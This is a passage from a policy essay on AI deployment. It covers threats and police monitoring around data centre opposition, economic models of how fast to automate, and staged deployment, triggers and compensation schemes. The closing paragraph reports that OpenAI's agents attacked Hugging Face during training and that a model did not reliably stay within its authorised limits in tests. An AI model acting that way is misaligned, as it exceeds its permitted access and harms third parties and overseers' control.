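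Threats have sometimes continued after opponents succeeded by lawful means. Marshall, Michigan, adopted a one-year moratorium on 3 August 2026, and within ten days police warned its councillors of a credible death threat connected with the data centre project. Nobody knows whether the sender opposed or supported the project. In Salix, the council postponed its vote on a moratorium after threats, then rejected the moratorium by three votes to two.

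### When police treat critics as a danger

In December 2025, a police intelligence centre in Philadelphia warned other agencies that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. The Intercept (2026) obtained the bulletin and reported that the centre admitted having no specific information about any plan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the centre relied on news articles, a journal article and federal reports, and expressed "medium confidence" in the threat to the region. The warning had some basis, because the centre had also found people online discussing whether to burn data centres down.

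Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* describes documents, obtained by Wired, in which US agencies grouped very different ideologies and even online trolling under "anti-tech extremism". A New York bureau predicted that within five years AI could fuel large protests that turn into unrest. An agency in West Virginia circulated a report on the "potential risks" of a website that maps data centre projects. Spencer Reynolds, a civil rights lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told Wired that agencies have long treated strong opinions as a step towards violence.

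Criticism also comes from the right. *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes*, an opinion column in The Blaze, objects to the federal government's decision to send marshals with the surveyors of a power line in Carroll County, Maryland, arguing that this made local opponents look dangerous before the debate had begun.

Watching all critics is a poor way to find attackers because attackers are rare. Suppose a million people actively oppose data centres and ten of them would attack somebody. A screening method that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous people and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the others will identify nine attackers and about 10,000 harmless citizens. No real method is nearly that accurate. If police question everyone flagged, more than 99.9 per cent of them will have done nothing wrong, and some will conclude that the authorities have taken the developers'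 side. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also notes that threats are a small fraction of online discussion, and that posting a hostile comment is different from planning an attack.

Researchers quoted in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* fear that mass surveillance of peaceful critics could push more people towards violence. McCabe cites the African National Congress, some of whose members formed an armed wing in 1961 after South African police killed protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation. A town council cutting off a speaker is not comparable to apartheid. The example supports the general claim that repression can push peaceful critics towards violence, but nobody has shown that this has already happened to an opponent of AI.

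There is better evidence that people in some places have fewer chances to object in public. Emporia, Kansas, arrested a person who clapped at a council meeting about a data centre. 404 Media's *City That Arrested Person for Clapping at Data Center Meeting* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after its leaders received death threats, the city held two meetings online and removed the public comment period. Marshall and Salix have also cancelled, moved or restricted meetings. In these towns, the people making threats did as much as the police to silence residents. Emporia's residents lost their chance to speak even though the mayor said the threats did not seem to come from local people.

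Police have to investigate a threat to shoot a councillor, particularly after Indianapolis, but they can do that without compiling files on people who map data centres or attend meetings. McCabe likewise recommends protecting vulnerable people while keeping political channels open. Some remedies take little effort. Tyrone Township's troubles began when a video circulated that showed officials declining to say whether they had signed secrecy agreements with developers. They had signed none, and the township's supervisor later told Gliha and Freeman that they could simply have said so.

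## Economic models of how fast to deploy

Deploying AI more slowly spares some people from losing their jobs, but it delays the technology's benefits for everyone. Several economists have tried to calculate the best speed, and their answers differ mainly because they consider different harms.

### Turnover instead of layoffs

Suppose an occupation has 100 workers, and each year 10 per cent of those remaining retire or move to other occupations, about the rate for American customer service representatives. AI eliminates half the jobs, and employers stop hiring until it has done so. If this takes one year, 10 workers leave on their own and employers dismiss 40. If it takes five years, 41 leave on their own and employers dismiss 9. If it takes seven years, 52 leave on their own and employers don't have to dismiss anyone.

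These results depend heavily on the turnover rate. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) studied Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerical and production work. They infer from how long these workers' pay stayed low that only about 2.7 per cent a year moved to jobs that machines had not disrupted. Retirement and the arrival of a new generation add about 2 percentage points. At the combined rate of 4.7 per cent, avoiding all layoffs takes about twice as long.

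| Time AI takes to remove half the posts | Dismissals per 100 workers, 10 per cent turnover | Dismissals per 100 workers, 4.7 per cent turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 45 |
| 5 years | 9 | 29 |
| 7 years | 0 | 21 |
| 15 years | 0 | 0 |

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) uses 10 per cent as the share of Americans who changed occupation each year around 1980, and also tests 7.2 per cent because mobility has since fallen. The 10 per cent rate is realistic as long as workers still have similar jobs to move to.

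Slower change also shifts part of the loss to young people. Without AI, employers in the example would hire 10 people a year, or 70 over seven years. If AI removes the posts in one year, employers hire nobody that year but then replace the 5 people who leave each year, hiring 30 in total. If AI removes the posts over seven years, they hire about 2. The slow path saves 40 people from dismissal but leaves newcomers with 28 fewer openings. American firms that adopt generative AI already seem to be reducing their junior staff by hiring less.

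### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms automate too fast, even if efficiency is the only goal, because they have no reason to wait for their workers to retire. A displaced worker's income falls while she retrains or looks for work, and later partly recovers. She would like to borrow against her future pay, but few banks lend against pay from a job the borrower hasn't found yet.

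Suppose a worker has $30,000 a year to live on while she retrains and $60,000 afterwards. Slower automation would give her $1,000 more now but $1,200 less later, because her new occupation pays better in a more productive economy. A firm that adds up dollars (ignoring interest) would count this as a loss of $200. But if a dollar is worth twice as much to her when her income is half as large, she gains from slower automation. If she could borrow, she would prefer faster automation and spend some of the later $1,200 early, and the case for slowing down would disappear.

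Beraja and Zorzi fitted a larger version of this model to American wages since 1980. In the model, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without government intervention and in 22 years under the best policy. The government slows automation by taxing investment in it, at a rate that starts at about 5 per cent, rises to about 6.5 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

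The overall gain is small, equivalent to consuming 0.20 per cent more for life. Workers in the automated occupations gain 0.80 per cent, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and later generations lose 0.08 per cent. In a 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi had put the overall gain at 4 per cent, so these estimates are sensitive to how economists build the model.

Paying people directly would be expensive. To help workers as much as the tax does, the government would have to give those whose jobs are automated an average of about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the long-run cost of the existing American programme for workers displaced by trade. A government that could tax very large AI profits might still be able to afford it.

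AI could strengthen the argument for slowing automation, because Beraja and Zorzi found that slowing it brings larger gains when wages in automated jobs fall behind faster than they did after 1980. But in their model, displaced workers can always move to another occupation. If AI can do every job, a slower transition gives people more years of pay but no new occupation to move to, and they will need income from something other than work.

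### Taxes that fade

Lehr and Restrepo also recommend temporary taxes on automation, in their case because the people who lose need the money more than those who gain. Their formula for the tax rate is roughly

(wages in the disrupted job ÷ spending on the machines) × (extra value of a dollar to its workers) × (percentage fall in their wages when machine use rises by 1 per cent).

Suppose the disrupted workers earn twice as much in total as firms spend on the machines. Suppose also that a dollar is worth 20 per cent more to these workers than to the average person, and that 1 per cent more machines lowers their wages by 0.2 per cent. The tax should then be 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8 per cent, leaving aside a similar term for workers elsewhere. Once half the workers have left, those who remain earn half as much in total, so the tax should be about 4 per cent, and it should be zero when everyone has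 left.

The tax supports wages in the disrupted job, so it helps the people still working there without officials having to decide who deserves help. Income support is harder to target. Lehr and Restrepo found that the best response to routine automation would have raised marginal income tax rates by only about one percentage point, because most of the extra support would have gone to people automation had not displaced.

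For routine jobs, they estimate that the best tax would have started at 7 to 16 per cent in the late 1980s. The tax is lower if workers can save, borrow and share risks with one another. If it starts at 7 per cent, it falls to 2.5 per cent by 2010. If workers can save, the best policy also holds back almost all the automation for the first four or five years, to give them time to save and find other jobs. With the tax, disrupted workers gain up to 1 per cent instead of losing 1 to 3 per cent. The tax reduces everyone else's 8 per cent gain by one or two percentage points.

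Slowing the technology itself is much worse than taxing its use. Imagine that a machine saves one firm $30 a day and another firm $3. A tax of $5 a day stops only the second firm from using it, so society loses $3 and the government collects $5 from the first. If the machine doesn't exist yet, society loses the whole $33 and the government collects nothing. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that if routine automation had advanced at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42 per cent lower, even with no tax on automation and after counting the benefit to the workers whom automation displaced. A pause in AI research is therefore a very different policy from a tax on replacing clerks, although people often call both "slowing down AI".

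Protection can also lead people to stay in an occupation with no future. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the government phases out the tax sooner, and in some versions of the model it later subsidises automation to encourage the remaining workers to leave.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, give the tax a clearer end date: the government should tax robots until today's routine workers retire. In their model, those workers can no longer move to other kinds of work, while young people choose their skills with robots in mind. The tax could last decades, since a 25-year-old clerk may have forty years left to work. The model assumes that young people can tell which skills will stay valuable, but someone who trained as a programmer in 2020 because software seemed safe from automation may have chosen wrongly.

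### Harms that are hard to reverse

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) gives a different reason for caution. A new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some industries may be unable to give it up by then. Possible harms include disinformation, cyberattacks and mass unemployment. The paper argues that adoption should start slowly and speed up if years pass without a disaster, because people can then be more confident that none is coming.

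In a simple version of their rule, an industry should switch from the old technology to the new one when

Q_N − Q_O > p × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (h − 1) × Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is this year's gain in output from switching. On the right, p is the chance that harm appears this year and the industry cannot go back. The square brackets contain the loss from being permanently stuck with the new technology, which is the old output given up plus the amount by which harm exceeds the new output. The harm is h times output, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

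Faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology later, because the harm grows with the technology's capabilities. The rule also divides that harm by ρ − g_N, which shrinks as growth gets faster, so the harm weighs more. The table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative figures to an industry where harm would be twice output, after twenty years without a disaster. People discount the future at 4 per cent, the old technology grows at 2 per cent, and its output in year 20 is set at 1.

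| | New technology grows at 2.6 per cent | New technology grows at 3.8 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in output this year | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Cost of being trapped | 131 | 767 |
| Expected cost of this year's risk | 0.27 | 1.61 |

The faster technology offers more than three times the gain but almost six times the expected cost, so while the industry should keep waiting in both cases, it should wait longer for the faster technology. Across the whole economy, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. The safest industries, however, should adopt the faster technology sooner, after about nine years instead of eighteen, because they face little potential harm.

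These dates are only illustrative. Acemoglu and Lensman started with a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous, double the median estimate of existential risk from a survey of AI experts. The calculation also fails if the technology grows faster than people discount the future, because its benefits then become infinite. Transformative AI makes the question of how fast to deploy urgent, but the model is least reliable for it because its growth might well exceed the discount rate of 4 per cent a year.

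A more robust conclusion is that firms will move too fast if they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt the most dangerous uses first, because those are the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve the outcome by letting low-risk industries adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait.

### Learning by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harms simply by waiting. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) that many harms appear only when people use a technology, so people learn nothing about those harms by waiting.

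Suppose a use of AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, with a 35 per cent chance that it also causes harm of 3 a year. People value next year's benefits and harms at 0.9 times this year's. If they adopt it everywhere, they find out by the end of the year whether it is harmful. The first year has an expected value of 1 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.05. If they can then stop, they continue only if the technology is safe, so the second year is worth 0.65 × 0.9, or about 0.59. The total is about 0.54, so they should adopt at once, even though they expect a slight loss in the first year.

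If they can't stop, adopting the technology everywhere has an expected value of about −0.10. But they could try it in some places first. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of places that use the technology. The best share in this example is 46 per cent, which gives an expected value of about 0.09, compared with zero for never trying it.

Gans compares how fast people should adopt AI when they can learn about its harms with how fast they should if they never could.

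| How people learn | They can stop using AI | They cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Faster | Slower if AI looked worthwhile anyway; often faster if it did not |
| By testing it in a laboratory | No difference | Slower if AI looked worthwhile anyway; no difference if it did not |

Laboratory tests can show whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but not what happens to a town when its largest employer replaces half its staff. Gans argues more generally that such tests reveal direct effects and miss those that arise as everyone adjusts. Unemployment and unrest are effects of the second kind. Layoffs are also hard to reverse, since a call centre's staff scatter within months of its closing. Gans's model therefore supports trials in a limited number of places, which resemble staged deployment.

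Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, also concludes that making firms liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. Liability suits harms with an identifiable victim and a defendant who can pay, but is much less suited to riots. If forty firms lay people off and a riot follows, a court could hardly decide how much of the riot each firm had caused.

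### Reforms that stop halfway

Governments must also be able to complete the reforms they begin. Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland (1995), who studied the transition from communism, argued that gradual reform is easier to start because people can reverse it with little loss if it goes badly.

In an invented example, a reform is equally likely to be worth 10 or to fail. If a government introduces all of it at once, undoing a failure costs 6, so the reform is worth 5 − 3 = 2 on average. If the government starts with a part that costs 1 and reveals whether the rest will work, undoing a failure costs only 2, and the reform is worth 5 − 1 − 1 = 3 on average. Voters who would reject the whole reform might also agree to try the first part.

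But making reforms easier to reverse also makes it easier for opponents to end a good one. In Dewatripont and Roland's theory, gradual reform continues if the halfway stage is so unsatisfactory that people would rather go on than stay there. Otherwise, those who benefit from the halfway stage may block further reform.

In 1990 Colombia's government planned to cut tariffs gradually, but it made most of the cuts within two years, partly because it feared that a change in the political climate would stop a slower reform. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the best policy would have kept a quarter of the original protection after ten years. The government's speed would have made sense only if about 20 per cent of the affected workers could move to other industries each year, and the real figure was about 3 per cent. Their estimate assumes that the slower reform would have survived, which the government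 doubted.

With AI, the order of the steps could determine who bears the losses. If companies are allowed to replace workers in the first stage and owe compensation only in the second, they will already have what they want when the second stage comes up for a vote. By then the workers may have little power to insist on compensation. China's dual-track reform avoided this problem for some years by protecting existing jobs and supplies from the start.

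### Adding the risk of unrest

These economists measure output, consumption or welfare. None of them models riots or attacks on courts, although Acemoglu and Lensman's "disaster" could in principle cover them. A rough calculation suggests how large the risk of unrest must be to change the best speed of deployment.

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that halving the speed of routine automation would have cost 0.42 per cent of consumption. Suppose that serious unrest would damage institutions enough to lower consumption permanently by 5 per cent. Halving the speed would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such unrest by more than 8.4 percentage points. Preventing brief unrest would justify less of a slowdown. Albania's national income fell by 7 per cent during the unrest of 1997 and recovered the next year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that loss is equivalent to losing about 0.35 per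 cent of income every year for ever. This is less than 0.42 per cent, so on income alone, halving the speed would not have been worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent such unrest. This calculation puts no value on the lives of the roughly 2,000 people who died.

Delay would cost far more if AI were transformative. If AI could raise incomes by 30 per cent and governments delayed all deployment for five years, the loss would be equivalent to about 6.5 per cent of today's income every year. That exceeds the permanent 5 per cent loss from unrest in the example, so the delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed all risk of unrest. A temporary tax on replacing workers is easier to justify because, in the models of Lehr and Restrepo and of Beraja and Zorzi, it does more good than harm even without counting unrest. Any violence it prevents is an additional benefit.

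The risk of unrest would also change how adoption should be spread over time. The welfare models mostly add up individual losses, so a thousand dismissals in one month count about the same as a thousand spread over a year. If crowds behave as Granovetter's threshold model predicts, the thousand in one month are more dangerous. A government worried about violence would therefore avoid sudden bursts of layoffs, even if that somewhat reduced output. It should be wary of the path Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, because adoption that starts slowly and then accelerates could concentrate job losses in the later years.

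Years without a disaster would also be less reassuring if the danger is unrest. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, ten such years reduce the estimated chance of danger from 20 to 13 per cent, however few industries have adopted the technology. That may be reasonable for a hidden technical flaw. But if riots would start only after a fifth of workers had lost their jobs, ten calm years in which only 2 per cent lost theirs would be almost no evidence about the risk. Local trials could mislead in the same way, because people who lose their jobs in a trial town can look for work in the next one.

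Advance notice is harder to judge. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, five years' warning helps because it lets workers save and retrain. But Powell's argument about shifting power implies that people who know when they will lose their leverage have a reason to fight before then. In France in 1995, people protested before spending cuts took effect. Notice is probably safer if compensation starts at the same time, so that workers are already receiving money while they still have the leverage to object if it stops.

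## What staged deployment would require in practice

California already requires companies to deploy driverless taxis in stages, with separate state permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering rides to the public. In October 2023, a taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits about three weeks later, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on driverless taxis the following year.

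Those permits protect road safety but not drivers' jobs. In 2023 the legislature voted to require a human operator in heavy self-driving lorries, which the drivers' union wanted partly to protect jobs, but the governor vetoed the bill. Staging AI deployment to protect workers would require the same power to stop a company, a way to tell when workers are losing too much, and money to compensate them.

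### A gate that someone can close

A model's developer can act fastest, because it decides which customers get which version. But it loses revenue from every customer it turns away. Its restrictions also stop mattering once someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Chips are harder to copy than software. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track advanced chips and build location checks into them, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. The same records could help enforce a limit on computing power, but such a limit cannot separate one use from another, because the same chip could help design a drug or process insurance claims.

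Governments could also license AI by how independently it acts. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where it can do whole tasks alone. By licensing AI agents, governments would aim to keep the economy in Tool World for longer, but tools eliminate jobs too. Suppose a clerk answers 20 customers an hour unaided, and 100 when she only has to approve AI-drafted replies. The software never acts without her, but her employer now needs one clerk instead of five, unless customers ask more questions.

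Permits for particular industries look more practical. Regulators already oversee banks, insurers and hospitals, and can inspect them whichever model they use, including an open one. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) suggests phasing adoption in critical sectors, and warns that delays inside firms may squeeze the disruption into short periods. A permit with a single start date could make that worse. If 200 insurers were waiting for that date, they might all dismiss their claims staff in the same month. A regulator would do better to limit how many posts each insurer can replace in a quarter.

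Most existing tests that AI models must pass before release don't measure their effect on jobs. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) recommends keeping deployment below a speed at which its economic model becomes explosive, and proposes compulsory evaluations and staged release as one way to do it. It cites the European Union's AI Act and the safety frameworks of the large AI companies as examples. Those frameworks test for dangerous capabilities, so a model could pass every test and still replace a large number of clerks.

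A regulator that never refuses a permit probably isn't controlling deployment. It is also a bad sign if governments postpone rules whenever the rules are about to take effect. President Trump rescinded the main American order on AI safety in January 2025, little more than a year after Joe Biden signed it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, in some cases until August 2028.

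### Triggers that arrive in time

Each stage needs a rule for when to delay it or let it go ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that security policy respond to what AI has shown it can do, and that labour policy respond to measured effects such as layoffs and falling pay. This avoids delaying a useful technology because of a mistaken forecast. But the approach assumes that disruption takes years, and the paper notes that governments also need years to build benefit systems and retraining programmes.

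When an occupation shrinks quickly, which is when help matters most, more of its posts disappear before a trigger can deliver that help. Suppose an occupation loses 3 per cent of its original posts every month, and help is due once a three-month average shows a loss of 10 per cent. Officials see the figure a month late, by which time 18 per cent of the posts have gone. If the legislature then takes six months to approve the money, the loss reaches 36 per cent. If the occupation lost only 0.5 per cent a month, the losses at those two points would be 11 and 14 per cent.

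Legislators can remove some of the delay by approving measures in advance. RAND's *Infinite Potential* recommends emergency fiscal tools that take effect automatically when displacement passes a threshold. The report draws on 26 crisis games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026, mostly with 10 to 16 former officials, executives and researchers at a time. These two-hour games show what experienced people worry about but don't test whether the tools would work, though there is some experience with tools of this type.

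The United States has paid extended unemployment benefits automatically since the 1970s. In the basic version, a state qualifies when at least 5 per cent of its insured workers are drawing benefits and that rate is at least 20 per cent higher than in the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so states were about to lose the payments while millions of people were still out of work. Congress had to let states compare their current rates with those of an earlier year. A trigger for AI that measured only recent changes would have the same flaw.

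| Indicator | How soon officials see it | What it misses | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff notices | Often 60 days before the layoff | Small cuts and posts left unfilled | Dismiss people in small batches |
| Benefit claims | About a week after people claim | Graduates, many freelancers, people whose benefits have run out | Press staff to resign; tighten eligibility |
| Job advertisements | Within days | Hiring without an advert | Advertise jobs that don't exist |
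| Pay in exposed occupations | Months | People who no longer work there | Move work to contractors |
| Labour share | A quarter or more, with later revisions | Who lost, and whether AI was the cause | Book profits abroad, which makes labour's domestic share look higher |

Wages may also be a better first indicator than layoffs. The economist Alex Imas, summarising research with colleagues at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before employment. If he is right, a trigger based on layoffs would activate late even with perfect data.

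*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues that support for workers is more effective before a firm files a layoff notice than after, and proposes a score of each occupation's exposure to AI as an early warning. On that score, 84 of 236 occupations in the San Francisco Bay Area pass the threshold for moderate risk by 2026. That is too many to delay deployment in all of them at once, and an exposed occupation will not necessarily lose jobs. The score would therefore be more useful for choosing which occupations to monitor than for deciding when to pause deployment.

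Employers also have little reason to report honestly. In 2025, New York added a question to its layoff form asking whether automation was a cause, and early press counts found that hardly any firms said yes. Firms would have even less reason to admit it if doing so could delay the next stage of deployment. Payroll records of the kind Brynjolfsson and colleagues use are harder to manipulate because firms need them to pay people. A sensible trigger would probably combine those records with benefit claims rather than rely on employers' explanations.

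### Compensation people can count on

Most governments would pay for help partly by taxing wages, the income that AI threatens. Suppose output is 100, workers receive 60 of it, and a 30 per cent tax on wages raises 18. AI then doubles output but cuts labour's share to 10 per cent of output, so wages fall to 20 and the same tax raises 6. Raising 18 again would require a 90 per cent tax rate. A 20 per cent tax on capital income would raise 36, up from 8 before the change.

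Growiec and colleagues explain why a lasting tax on AI capital would need to fall on hardware rather than software. In their model, AI software can spread to every available machine, so it becomes abundant and its share of income eventually shrinks towards zero. Computers, robots and other hardware stay scarce, so nearly all income eventually goes to their owners. A "token tax" on the use of AI models could therefore reduce inequality for a while, when AI companies may be earning a great deal, but would later raise almost nothing. This result depends on AI being able to do every essential task and on hardware remaining the bottleneck, which nobody can yet confirm.

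The best tax may change as AI's effects unfold. Cheng and Schaal (2026), in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, expect these effects to come in several waves, each calling for different policies. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) similarly treat the fall in labour's share of income as a first stage. According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood find that consumption taxes could raise much of the revenue at that stage but could fail later if AI systems absorb resources for purposes other than human consumption.

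Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish the return an investor needs from any return above it. If a company would build a data centre for a 5 per cent return and earns 25 per cent, the government can tax the other 20 percentage points without stopping the project. In practice, it is hard to know what return an investor needed. For example, a developer that expected four out of five projects to fail would need a high return on the one that worked.

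A basic income reduces inequality only if the way it is funded also reduces inequality. Growiec and colleagues point out that the payment also has to grow with the economy. A fixed payment of $10,000 is a fifth of an average income of $50,000, but less than a twelfth of the average after ten years of growth at 10 per cent a year. Capital owners would have reason to lobby for slower increases, so a payment that lags behind profits is an early sign that the bargain is failing.

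Giving people a share of capital, which economists call universal basic capital, avoids the indexing problem because the payment grows with profits. One proposal would have large firms hand part of their stock to a public fund that pays everyone equally. Each firm's contribution could depend on its sales in the country, to discourage firms from moving abroad. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their stakes. Russians could sell their privatisation vouchers, and many did so for very little.

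The United States has started something similar on a tiny scale. The government is putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028, which would grow to about $3,400 by age 18 at 7 per cent a year. A fund large enough to pay every American adult $10,000 a year would need about $54 trillion at a 5 per cent return, which is most of the value of the American stock market. No government could buy that much quickly. It would have to start while AI companies were still cheap relative to what they might later be worth, which is a reason to tie the purchase of stakes to the early stages of deployment.

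*Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites the Alaska Permanent Fund as a precedent for public ownership. The fund invests part of the state's oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, so politicians can decide how much residents receive even though the public owns the fund. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

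Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* raises the same worry, that people living on a basic income depend on a state that may stop supporting them. As a deliberately extreme case, it considers giving each citizen some equipment with a switch that could shut it down or destroy it. That would restore the leverage that workers now get from strikes. It would also give every household a means of sabotage, and one person in a quarrel could destroy equipment that others needed. Individual accounts that courts can enforce are a more realistic protection, as long as the courts stay independent.

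Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, judge policies by how well they protect people's welfare and agency, how feasible they are and how well they last across different futures. The research version favours a phased strategy built around a negative income tax. Under such a tax, the government might guarantee $12,000 a year and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone earning $10,000 would receive a $7,000 payment, and someone earning $24,000 would receive nothing. The payment rises when a person's earnings fall, without a separate trigger.

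This is cheaper than a basic income while most people have jobs. If nobody had earnings, it would pay everyone the full guarantee and become a basic income, so it would face the funding problem that Growiec and colleagues describe. The two proposals are reasonably compatible, because one is about who should be paid and the other is about where the money can come from. *Economic Policy for AGI* ranked 24 policies using an automated evaluation by multiple agents, which is a weak substitute for trying the policies. Both economists also work for a company that would be taxed.

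AI companies could commit to sharing extraordinary profits before they make them, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company gives up little by promising this while such profits are unlikely, but it may abandon the promise once they become more likely. OpenAI agreed in 2019 to cap its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025, when enormous profits had become easier to imagine, it removed the cap and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead.

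A regulator could require a firm to deposit a year's pay for each worker whose job it plans to automate before it does so. An insurer with 500 clerks earning $45,000 a year would deposit $22.5 million. Dismissed clerks would collect from the deposit, and the insurer would get back the share for anyone who left by choice, which would give it a reason to wait for ordinary turnover. But a new firm that never employed clerks would deposit nothing, so a tax or public stake would have to apply to its profits.

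A guaranteed income may not satisfy everyone who loses a job. In Jacobs's survey, 55 per cent of those who valued their jobs mainly for status said that if they lost their role and received such an income, they would look for other paid work or start a business. As long as some work remains, shorter hours would preserve more of what these people want. If AI removes a fifth of the work, for example, ten people working four days a week can do what eight would do in five.

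### Complaints and appeals

Veilleux-Lepage's tempo problem, in which harm occurs faster than institutions can settle the resulting grievances, can be partly measured by case backlogs. If a tribunal can hear 1,000 cases a month and 5,000 people apply each month, the backlog reaches 48,000 after a year, and the last person in it will wait four more years. A government could delay the next stage of deployment until the wait fell below a few months, and it would find a backlog harder to explain away than an opinion poll.

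Germany gives workers a say before large layoffs. Firms with more than 20 employees generally have to negotiate compensation with the works council, which staff elect, and an arbitration board can impose terms if the two sides disagree. New firms are exempt for their first four years, which helps entrepreneurs but could leave out the AI companies most likely to take business from older employers.

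People can win individual appeals without ending the practice they challenged. From 2016, the Australian government used an automated comparison of tax and benefit records to demand money from welfare recipients. Tribunal members ruled as early as 2017 that the method was unlawful, but the government accepted those rulings only in the individual cases and kept using the method. It stopped in late 2019, after more than 400,000 people had received false or inflated demands. For AI layoffs or benefit decisions, someone would need the power to correct the whole system when the same complaint keeps succeeding.

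### Rivals, borders and open models

A developer that withholds a model for six months gives software companies useful time to repair security flaws. The delay does little for clerks, because at 10 per cent turnover a year only about 5 per cent of them will have left their jobs by then. Protecting jobs takes years, but open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so the restriction has to apply to the employers who use AI as well as to the companies that make it.

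Countries can stage some kinds of deployment without coordinating with each other. A country can limit how fast its hospitals, banks and local government replace staff without slowing AI research, and patients rarely go abroad for routine care. Coordination matters more for services that are easily supplied from another country. If Britain restricted automated call centres, British firms could buy the same service from abroad, and British clerks would still lose their jobs. Rising imports of a service while domestic permits go unused would be a sign that firms were avoiding the limits this way.

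Slowing the most advanced models requires much wider agreement. Participants in RAND's games found no easy way to choose between faster adoption, which could worsen unrest at home, and slower adoption, which could lose ground to China. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses can resolve this dilemma. They expect states to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, possibly including physical attacks on data centres. Governments seeking stability would then be among those who attack AI property.

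The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, a negotiated alternative called Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal that frees each country from the fear that the other will race ahead.

Plan A is unusual in linking the gate to compensation. Companies can build robots and AI chips only in monitored zones and with a permit, and permit revenue funds a citizens' dividend. Growiec and colleagues note that this is harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because the state collects the money before anyone builds the machine. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes a text with a cap of 80 million American robots in 2032, after growth of up to fourfold a year, and permits at about $200,000 each. Selling 60 million new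 permits at that price would raise $12 trillion, or roughly $35,000 for each American.

Even with this cap on robots, workers would lose their jobs quickly. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Plan A mainly provides time to make AI safe, and relies on the dividend to keep people content. *Plan A by AI 2040* also predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious split of the permits for countries to converge on.

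Some computing power would escape any cap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that a government could not secretly gather 5 or 10 per cent of the world's consumer computers for a forbidden project. But if production of consumer hardware roughly doubled, Plan A might have to limit those machines too, or require their chips to be redesigned so that they could not train AI.

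Domestic competition law is a further obstacle. Competitors that agree to sell less of a product risk breaking it, even if their motives are good. A government would have to authorise such an agreement, and ought to check that it wasn't simply a way to keep prices up.

### The stages that already exist

AI companies already hold back some models, though not to protect jobs. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. It began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later, planned to reach paying ChatGPT users within days, and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A delay of days gives a company time to watch for some kinds of misuse, but it is too short for an employer to plan around retirements.

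OpenAI has also stopped work when its systems misbehaved. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, and announced a broader pause in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. These decisions, all made for security reasons, must have been expensive, so they are fair evidence that a company can halt its own training and releases.

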